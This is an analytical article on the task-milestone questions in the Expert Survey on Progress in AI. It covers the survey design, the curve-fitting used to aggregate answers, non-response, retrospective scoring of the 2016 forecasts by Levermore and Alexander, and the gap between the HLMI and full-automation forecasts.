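# Task milestones in expert surveys of AI progress

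## How the surveys ask when AI will do a task

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a repeated survey of machine learning researchers about the future of their field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some questions concern AI in general, such as when machines will outdo people at everything. Others concern a single described task, called a task milestone, such as "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."

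Each researcher assigned the laundry task gave three estimates. Half the sample estimated how many years would pass before the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Thirty people answered the laundry question in 2016, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance of feasibility within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022.

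Surveys ask AI researchers about tasks such as laundry mainly because people can check the answers. A forecast that machines will surpass people at everything in 45 years can't be checked for decades. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported that the 2016 respondents expected 20 of the survey's 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, and argued that these near dates would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". However, each person answered for only four tasks, so the design is better suited to testing the group than individuals.

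### The samples and the task list

The first survey went to everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Later surveys kept nearly all the questions and invited a wider group of researchers.

| Survey | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | All 2015 NIPS and ICML authors the team contacted | 352 | 21% | 32 |
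| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Grace ran the fourth survey in 2024 and still listed its results as forthcoming in October 2025.

Each participant received four tasks at random, so the date for each task is based on far fewer people than took the survey. In 2016 each task got between 24 and 52 answers. The task of beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 got 24, or about a dozen for each form of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports around 250 answers per task in 2023. The 2016 date for a single task is therefore much less reliable than a 2023 date.

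Random assignment also meant that tasks were not matched to expertise. A specialist in learning theory was as likely as a roboticist to be asked about folding laundry, and NIPS and ICML had few roboticists. Grace and colleagues (2017) found some reassurance in a separate survey by Toby Walsh, in which robotics and AI experts gave dates for human-level machines close to those given by the machine learning authors. They acknowledged that the groups might still differ on other topics, and folding laundry is a likely example.

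The original 32 tasks include transcribing speech in a noisy room, writing a high-school history essay, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 and winning the World Series of Poker. The standard of performance varies by task. The machine must match a median shop employee at laundry, a fluent but unskilled bilingual at translation, and the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. Several tasks also restrict how the machine may learn. For the board game Go, it must beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. The questionnaire gave lifetime totals of perhaps 50,000 games for the champion Lee Sedol and perhaps a hundred million for DeepMind's program AlphaGo.

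In 2022 and 2023 the team carried over all the 2016 tasks, including any it might have judged already achieved. In 2023 it added seven:

- build a website that handles payments, from the front end to the secure payment integration
- fine-tune an open-source large language model so that it improves on a set benchmark
- find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users
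- replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference
- carry out a new machine learning study and write a paper that such a conference could accept
- install the electrical wiring in a new house
- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems

The seven new items are whole jobs that a client might give a contractor, whereas most of the old items isolate one skill. All seven must be done "without more input from humans", and four start from only a one-sentence description of the job or research question. The difference is clearest in programming, where the old task is to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm like quicksort, given a specification and several examples, and the new one is to build a working commercial site.

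### What counts as feasible

Every task question defines a task as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs could make it work in less than a year after deciding to do it. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the full wording.

A task can count as feasible even if no machine has done it and no product is on sale. It could remain in that state for years while every capable lab spends its money elsewhere. There is also no general limit on cost. The laundry robot must match the employee's quality and speed, but it can be far more expensive. Anyone checking the forecasts later can therefore take a public demonstration as proof that a task is feasible, but can't take the lack of one as proof that it isn't.

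The two general questions use a stricter standard. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

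Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes at the end of a series. Respondents first estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and only then consider all occupations. The two definitions are nearly the same, but the resulting forecasts are decades apart.

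AI Impacts warned readers of the 2016 results against mixing questions about tasks with questions about occupations. The charts in the 2017 paper put "math research", a narrow task (proving publishable theorems), on the same timeline as "AI researcher", a whole job. A whole job ought to come later than a narrow task even if the subject matter were the same, so the later date for "AI researcher" doesn't show that AI research is harder than math research.

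### From three numbers to one date

The laundry question had two framings, and each participant saw the same one throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance that AI could do the task within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, which the team kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.

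The fixed-years framing yields later forecasts, although the choice of framing should logically make no difference. Someone with settled beliefs has a curve in mind that gives the probability that the task will be feasible by each future date, and the two framings sample different points on it. Grace and colleagues (2017) found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they combined the two.

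Answers such as "50% in 8 years" and "30% by year 10" cannot be averaged directly, so combining them takes a four-step procedure.

1. Take a respondent's three pairs of year and probability. Both framings produce such pairs.
2. Fit a smooth curve to them. The team uses the cumulative gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two parameters fix each curve: a shape, which governs how long the slow start lasts, and a scale, which stretches the time axis. The software picks the pair that makes the sum of squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve as small as possible.
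3. Average the curves vertically. If F₁(t), F₂(t), … Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that the n respondents' curves give for t years ahead, the aggregate forecast is F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
4. Find the t at which F(t) equals 50%. Added to the date of the survey, this gives the 50% year of the aggregate forecast.

An invented example shows what the averaging does. Respondent A gives AI a 10% chance of doing a task within about 5 years, a 50% chance within about 10 and a 90% chance within about 20. A gamma curve with shape 3.5 and scale 3.2 passes close to those points. Respondent B expects AI to do the task later and is much less certain, answering about 10, 40 and 105 years for the same chances. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 34 matches those answers well.

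| Years ahead | A's curve | B's curve | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 10% | 30% |
| 16 | 81% | 18% | 50% |
| 25 | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 79 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The aggregate reaches 50% at about 16 years, whereas the average of the two people's 50% dates, 10 and 40 years, is 25. The aggregate is closer to A's date because A's probability rises quickly. By year 16 most of that rise has happened, so the mean of the two probabilities can reach 50% even though B's is still low. B's lower probabilities have more effect at later dates, keeping the aggregate below 90% until about year 79.

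An aggregate 50% year is not the same as the median respondent's answer, and the published reports do not always make this clear. AI Impacts explains that "median" in the 2017 paper's main timeline means the 50% point of the averaged curve. For writing a New York Times bestseller, that point was 33 years away, while the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing said 30 years.

Fitting a curve also introduces error, because a two-parameter curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. (A's curve gives 13%, 49% and 92% where A said 10%, 50% and 90%.) Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses. In the worst cases, the gamma curve passed through two of the points and missed the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within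 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Respondents never saw the curves, so they could not object to them.

Even so, the combined forecasts hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that match all three points exactly. The choice in the third step mattered more. For HLMI, FAOL and the four named occupations, taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean gave a more confident forecast, with lower probabilities at first and higher ones later. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. The mean is a defensible convention, but the 50% years depend partly on it.

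In 2023 the team first cleaned the data, starting with 17,793 sets of answers to the timing questions. It removed 555 in which the probability fell as time went on, which is impossible, and 568 that were incomplete, along with smaller groups of unusable replies. It corrected answers that gave a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10". It kept answers of "never" and set the number of years to 100 million.

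### Who answers

Only 15% to 21% of the researchers invited to each survey responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection bias among the known faults of expert surveys, since researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more willing to take part. If so, the surveys' dates for tasks would be too early.

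The team tried to prevent this mainly by recruiting broadly and saying little about the topic. It wrote to authors individually, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which 1,003 researchers were offered payment and another 1,003 were not. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes.

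It also compared those who answered with those who did not. In 2016 the authors called the differences small, although by their own figures respondents averaged fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). In 2023 people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so the lower response rate in Asia should make the aggregate forecast later, which is the opposite of the effect the 2026 review suspects.

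These comparisons concern HLMI and reveal little about individual tasks. The best evidence on the tasks comes from 2023, when the survey pool was widened and Grace and colleagues could compare researchers from the two original conferences with researchers from the four new venues. On 30 of the 32 older tasks, the two groups' 50% years differed by less than 0.6 years. The exceptions were playing all Atari games, with a gap of 4.5 years, and telephone banking, with a gap of 1.3 years. Any error in the task dates is therefore unlikely to stem from which of these venues the researchers published in. People who don't answer surveys could still think differently.

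On 31 October 2025, Grace responded to recurring criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. To the complaint that many respondents seemed to have skipped questions, Grace replied that the software had sent most questions to a random fraction of the sample, and that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Grace defended the 15% response rate with two comparisons. An analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, had a response rate of 4%.

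Much of the FAQ defends the survey's findings on human extinction, where critics suspect that worried researchers are over-represented. The replies about skipping questions and dropping out also apply to the task questions. They are convincing, except that they don't address the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. Grace also conceded that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when a question is framed differently, and advised readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

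## Two readings of the early record: useful forecasts or guesses at difficulty

By early 2023, the dates for some of the 2016 forecasts had passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the forecasts for all 32 tasks and concluded that the respondents had done fairly well. Three months later, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander reached much the same conclusion about the 2016 forecasts, but largely withdrew it after looking at the answers from 2022.

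Grace and colleagues (2017) gave reasons both to trust and to doubt expert forecasts. They pointed out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular even though single breakthroughs were unpredictable, and that combining many people's predictions can greatly improve on a random individual's. But they also cited a long study of political experts whose predictions were worse than crude extrapolation.

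### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

Levermore used the median respondent's answer for each task from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. For writing simple Python code, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. A task counts as feasible if a lab could do it in under a year. Levermore therefore reasoned that any task feasible 5.5 years after the survey should have been done publicly by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. The panel expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by that date. Levermore judged that 10 were, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and thought this count was probably conservative because labs don't disclose everything they can do.

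The total can be accurate even when forecasts of individual tasks are bad, so Levermore also computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the task was done, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.19 in the first version. Levermore later changed two verdicts, counting StarCraft 2 as not done and explaining a program's moves in a game as done, which raised the score to 0.21.

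Two comparisons help interpret that number. The first tests whether the panel's dates were too early or too late overall. Levermore multiplied every date by 1.5, then divided every date by 1.5, and both changes made the score worse. The first version gives scores of 0.26 and 0.27, but its summary and body match them to opposite cases. The revised figures are 0.26 for the later dates and 0.29 for the earlier ones. The second comparison tests whether the panel knew which tasks would come first. Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, which keeps the overall pace but destroys the order, and got 0.31.

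Levermore worried that a shortcut in the method was unfair to the experts. Each forecast was rounded down to the nearest probability that the median respondent had stated, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. The Python forecast therefore counted as 10%, although 5.5 years is well past the 3-year mark. With the medians that AI Impacts published, the calculation is easy to reproduce:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Judged reached | Sum of squared gaps |
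|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. More than two-thirds of the total comes from six tasks that were achieved even though the panel had, on this rounding, given them only a 10% chance. Each of these adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead puts Python at 24%, which cuts its penalty to 0.57. But it also raises the penalty on tasks where the panel was too confident. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds within 4 years and a 90% chance within 6. No program had done it, so rounding to 50% gives a penalty of 0.25, while a straight line gives 80% and a penalty of 0.64. Over all 32 tasks the two effects nearly cancel, and the score becomes 0.22.

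A more serious problem is that the panel's score is barely better than a simple benchmark. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 tasks to be done, but had no idea which, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The panel therefore succeeded mostly by getting the total right, which was a real achievement in 2016, when the total was still unknown.

The shuffling test overstates the real forecasts' advantage, because Levermore ran only one shuffle and it scored worse than average. It scored 0.31, against 0.21 for the real forecasts, but the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. The panel probably knew something about the order, but not much.

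The panel's errors also followed a pattern. Five of the six surprises in the 10% row involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of open question and explaining game moves. The sixth is turning a video into a 3D scene. The four tasks that the panel gave at least a 50% chance but that had not arrived are laundry and three video-game tasks. *Language models surprised us* describes the same split, with progress in language ahead of the 2016 forecasts and progress in games and robotics behind them.

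### Alexander's second look

Alexander graded the 2016 panel on the year by which its median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of achieving each task. Six dates were too early and six were too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the panel's 10% and 90% dates.

The 2022 survey used the same tasks as the 2016 survey. Only about 6% of its respondents had taken part in an earlier round, so the panel was close to a new sample from the same population. Alexander found that nine tasks had been achieved earlier than this second panel expected, and none late or on time.

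| Task | 50% year, 2016 panel | 50% year, 2022 panel | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factoid questions | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
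| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a program's game moves | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

AI reached eight of the nine milestones before the date by which the panel gave it a 10% chance of doing so. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside a 90% interval, but a range that leaves out 10% at each end covers only 80%. The tally may also make the panel look more accurate than it was. Alexander's table for 2016 marks the 3D video task as reached in 2021 and speech transcription as reached in 2022, but the table for 2022 lists both as open. Marking them as reached in both tables would raise the nine to eleven.

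Poker is the most awkward case. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone. Three years later, the median respondent still expected AI to need another five years to reach it.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. To check this, Alexander looked at five tasks that ChatGPT could do about three months after the survey closed. No machine had publicly done them when the researchers answered, so these were not trick questions, yet the median answers ranged from four to ten years. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it in less than a year, so these tasks were already feasible.

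Alexander argues that respondents mostly choose a distance that sounds right for the difficulty. He starts from Platt's Law, an old joke that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away, which is far enough that nobody asks for details and near enough to sound hopeful. In the survey, tasks that sounded easy got about three years, medium-sounding ones five to ten, and hard-sounding ones about fifty. If "six years" means "hard, but people are making progress", people will say it in 2016 and again in 2022. When the task is achieved in 2023, the 2016 group looks prescient and the 2022 group looks foolish, though both made the same guess.

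### How far the dates slid

This account makes a prediction. If people had stable beliefs and learned nothing new, their dates would stay put between the two surveys. If they were only signalling difficulty, every date would slide by six years. The median slide was three years, and Alexander concluded that the truth lay about halfway. (The mean was only one year, because the dates for proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller jumped forward by 29, 24 and 14 years.)

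However, few tasks moved later by about three years. Nine dates moved by a year or less in either direction, and twelve moved later by five years or more. Of the 15 tasks that the 2016 panel put exactly ten years away, the 2022 panel put eight exactly five years away, so their dates hardly moved. Respondents signalling a fixed distance would have said ten years again, but the 2022 panel gave that answer for only three of the 15: running the five-kilometre race, learning a random computer game, and answering questions with no settled answer.

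Some of the long slides were also unavoidable. According to Alexander's table, the dates forecast in 2016 for telephone banking, StarCraft 2, laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes had all arrived by 2022 without AI having done the tasks. The slides that fit Alexander's account best are in the forecasts for tasks AI had already done or was about to do, such as poker, which slid by eight years, and factoid questions, which slid by five and a half.

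The answers look like rough guesses. Fifteen of the 32 medians in 2016 were exactly ten years, for tasks as different as transcribing speech and outrunning the fastest humans through a city. But rough guesses can still contain information, and the second panel's answers were consistent with the first's for about half of the ten-year tasks.

Alexander also measured how well the 2022 panel ranked the tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. The panel expected Angry Birds to be the first task achieved, but AI still hadn't achieved it in 2023, perhaps because no leading lab was interested in trying. Alexander's result is close to that of Levermore's shuffling test once the unlucky draw is set aside, although the two seem to conflict at first. In Levermore's data, which come from a different panel, the correlation between the rounded probabilities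 and the outcomes is about 0.3. This is a slightly different measure, and a good part of the correlation comes from poker alone. Both panels seem to have ranked the tasks a little better than chance.

Alexander also saw some value in the forecasts, and considered even a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 better than no information. Grace and colleagues took a similar position in their paper on the later surveys. They saw signs that their respondents were not accurate across the range of questions, but noted that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

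### Grading after one year

The 2022 survey accepted answers until 3 August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Alexander's article came out in June 2023. The earliest 50% year was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no forecast could yet be late when Alexander graded the panel. Each task had either come early or was still pending. The score of nine early and none late therefore doesn't show whether the panel was too cautious overall, because an optimistic panel would also have had no late tasks by then.

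The number of early arrivals is better evidence. Eight tasks arrived by mid-2023 that the panel had given less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Even if the panel had given all 32 tasks odds that low, accurate forecasts would have meant about three arrivals at most. But the eight arrivals were not independent, because five of the nine tasks in the table arrived with ChatGPT, and a panel that failed to foresee it would get all five wrong. Alexander's check for trick questions has a related weakness, since it uses five tasks chosen because they arrived early.

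The objection does not apply to poker, image grouping and Python. By Alexander's dates, AI had done all three before the survey opened, so the right answer for each was zero years. The median answers were five, three and three years respectively, and later events cannot make those good forecasts. The question allowed an answer of zero, since a few respondents gave it.

Three tasks are a small sample, and it is clearer for some than for others that AI met the milestone. The Python task assumes the system is given only a specification and some examples of sorting, but the code-writing models of 2021 had trained on public code that included many sorting programs. Whether they met that condition depends on whether "given" covers training. The case for poker is stronger, although Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker.

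These cases show that the typical respondent did not know the state of the art on the task in question, which is unsurprising, since the survey did not match tasks to expertise. People who don't know how far the field has come must rely mostly on how hard the task sounds, which is close to Alexander's account. It doesn't follow that the dates for tasks still undone in 2022 were also too late.

Levermore's grading is better evidence because it covered a longer period. Eight of the 2016 tasks had reached or passed their 50% date by Levermore's 5.5-year mark. Four of these had been achieved (poker, image grouping, sorting and factoid questions) and four had not, which is about what a well-calibrated panel should expect. The other 24 tasks had not yet reached their 50% dates, so this grading, too, could only show whether any had been achieved early.

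### Three dates for one essay

Alexander's favourite example of the first panel's skill is the history essay. The table lists 2023 as both the panel's forecast and the year AI wrote one, but the abstract of the 2016 survey's paper gives the forecast as 2026. Both forecasts come from the same 42 respondents.

| Statistic | Years from 2016 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, fixed-probabilities half | 7 | 2023 |
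| Aggregate forecast, both halves | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Median respondent, fixed-years half | 20 | 2036 |

Alexander used the first row, which left out the half of respondents who had answered in the other form. Their median answers were a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within twenty. The exactly correct forecast therefore came from roughly 20 people who happened to get the framing that tends to produce earlier dates. The official aggregate was three years too late, which is respectable for a 2016 forecast but not uncanny.

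The date when AI could first write an essay that would earn high grades is no more exact than the forecast. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet do this. Alexander's article opens by saying that AI began writing such essays in 2022, but lists 2023 in its table.

The poker forecast was more accurate. The aggregate was 3.6 years from mid-2016, or about the start of 2020, within months of Pluribus.

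## Do the answers agree with each other and with forecasts of full automation?

In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. It reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2116. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL means that they could do the same for every occupation.

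The task dates and the HLMI date are compatible. HLMI can't arrive before AI can do the hardest task that people do, and six tasks on the list were forecast to be more than ten years away, among them wiring a new house, writing a publishable machine learning paper and proving publishable theorems. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, which appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, is much harder to explain.

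| Survey | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 10% year | FAOL, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

All of these come from aggregate forecasts. The main text of the 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues gives only the 50% year for the 2022 FAOL forecast. The paper also dates the 2016 FAOL forecast to 2136, but Grace and colleagues reported it in 2017 as 122 years, which would make it 2138.

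AI Impacts has announced the results of the 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle ends "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no years for HLMI, FAOL or any task.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A job consists of tasks, or is itself one complicated task. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should therefore be able to do every job, so the HLMI date should be no earlier than the FAOL date. A former AI Impacts employee reports in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that Katja Grace originally meant "task" this broadly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, argued that the two dates together make no sense. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap.

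Each respondent was randomly assigned only one of the two questions (in 2023, 1,714 answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL). With samples this large, the two groups should hold nearly the same views on average. In the aggregate forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL had less than 20%, since Adamczewski puts the 20% year for FAOL at 2051. Anyone who thinks HLMI implies FAOL must give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so for the average for FAOL to be more than 30 points lower, at least 30% of respondents would have to give FAOL a lower probability than HLMI if they answered both questions.

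Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Suppose respondents gave FAOL the same 50% chance by 2047 if science continued without major disruption, and no chance otherwise. An overall chance below 20% would then mean that they put the probability of no major disruption below 40% (0.2 / 0.5), and so thought a major disruption within 24 years was more likely than not. The former employee notes that COVID did not delay AI by decades, and doubts that most people read the wording closely enough for the condition to matter.

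The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. The FAOL question came after questions about four named occupations and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents therefore had the hardest cases in mind when they estimated when full automation would happen, while those asked about HLMI had no such prompt. If this explains the gap, the later date isn't necessarily the worse estimate, because full automation depends on the job that is hardest to automate.

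The former employee suggests that the easier tasks on the list may also have shaped what people took "every task" to mean. That could only happen if they saw the tasks first. In 2016 the HLMI question came near the start and the tasks near the end, but the gap was 75 years.

Respondents may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. A task sounds narrow and well specified, while a job includes broad responsibilities that nobody has written down. The former employee's best guess is that something like this explains the gap. People may instead imagine tasks as mental work and jobs as including physical work, but this fits the data less well, because the date for automating AI researchers, who work mostly at computers, was also later than the HLMI date. Other respondents may have considered adoption, despite being told to consider only feasibility. They would then be predicting that employers will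 keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines can do the work better and for less money.

The evidence behind the year 2116 is also thin. Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so the average passes 50% at a time when few individuals think the odds are even. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the average rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a point a year, so a five-point change in the average answer would move the date by about a decade. This slow rise probably explains why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. Half the sample gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so their contribution to the curve after 2073 is extrapolated.

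The survey also asked respondents to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But a research area is much closer to a set of technical tasks than to a job, so the agreement with the HLMI forecast doesn't settle which of the two forecasts is better.

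### Surgeons, AI researchers and an unsolved problem

Three other items came after HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI covers everything people do at work. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports a forecast of 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which is three years later than HLMI. The dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were later than for any of the 39 tasks.

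For the two jobs, this is a contradiction if a job consists of tasks. People already do surgery and AI research, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers could do both. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, so a patient's preference for a human surgeon doesn't resolve the contradiction. A respondent could defend the order only if they believed that a job is more than its tasks or expected a major disruption.

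The mathematics forecast might not contradict the HLMI forecast. HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers, and no human had solved the open problems when the researchers answered. Dávid Matolcsi, whom the former employee credits with the point, observed that nobody knows whether such problems are within human ability. Machines could surpass every mathematician and still not solve them. Different people also answered the two questions, and three years is a small difference between forecasts this uncertain. The forecast for proving publishable theorems, which people do all the time, was 22 years, two years before HLMI.

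The 2016 survey had fewer of these reversals. The 50% year for surgeons was 2053, eight years before HLMI. But the forecasts for AI researchers were already later than the whole sample's forecast of 45 years for HLMI. They were 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The group that had studied in Asia also gave 104 years for the automation of all occupations, five years before AI research. The meaning of "task" can't explain that reversal, because AI research is one of the occupations. But the difference and the group were both small, so curve fitting or a few skipped questions could have produced it.

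### The same question in two forms

Asking about fixed probabilities rather than fixed years changes the answers less than asking about tasks rather than occupations, but the effect is still large. In 2023, the half of the sample given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the half given fixed years put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years combines the two.

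Adamczewski lists the median answers as respondents gave them, before any curve fitting:

| Question | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years: chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 | 0%, 2% and 10% |

The median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in one half of the respondents and 30% in the other. Both halves dated FAOL far later than HLMI, so the gap between tasks and jobs doesn't come from mixing the framings. Framing also affected answers about single occupations. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave retail sales a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043, but only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date at 2043 or later.

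The answers about tasks showed the effect in 2016. One half of the respondents were asked how many years away a 50% chance was of AI composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and their median answer was 10 years. The other half were asked for the chance within 10 years, and their median answer was 27.5%. The survey team had found the same effect when it tested the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers.

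The team described the effect as consistent, but Levermore disagreed after checking ten of the 2016 tasks with forecasts at the ten-year mark. The fixed-years answers were later for five tasks, including transcribing speech and playing a random new computer game. They were the same for three and earlier for two (translating a newly discovered language and producing a fake new song by a particular artist). The effect therefore does not appear in every published median. This is weaker evidence against a general tendency, because each 2016 median came from only about 12 to 26 people, and samples that small would produce some ties and reversals even if the effect were the same for every task.

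*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a separate survey from 2019. It reported that the half of respondents given fixed probabilities gave 57% shorter timelines for human-level AI, but its regression predicts the logarithm of the timeline, so the coefficient of −0.57 corresponds to a reduction of about 43%. The paper left the cause to future research. One possibility is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% presupposes that it will, while someone with doubts can easily answer a fixed-years question with 0% or 2%.

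### Near and far forecasts

If researchers had one connected picture of the future, news that changed their dates for tasks would usually change their dates for HLMI too. Both changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, for an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. Framing doesn't fully explain the HLMI shift, because even the 34-year forecast from the fixed-years half in 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

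Over the longer period the two moved in opposite directions. HLMI came 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, yet 15 of the 18 tasks plotted in the 2017 paper moved later, as did truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. (Some of these delays were unavoidable, because the original dates had passed.)

A coherent forecaster could move the HLMI date 13 years earlier while moving the average task by only one year, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks. But the timing of the changes doesn't fit this explanation. In Alexander's comparison of the 2016 and 2022 medians, the dates for publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition and a bestselling novel moved 14 to 29 years earlier, while many easier tasks moved later. The HLMI date moved by one year over that period. Its 13-year drop came after the 2022 survey, when the average task moved by one year.

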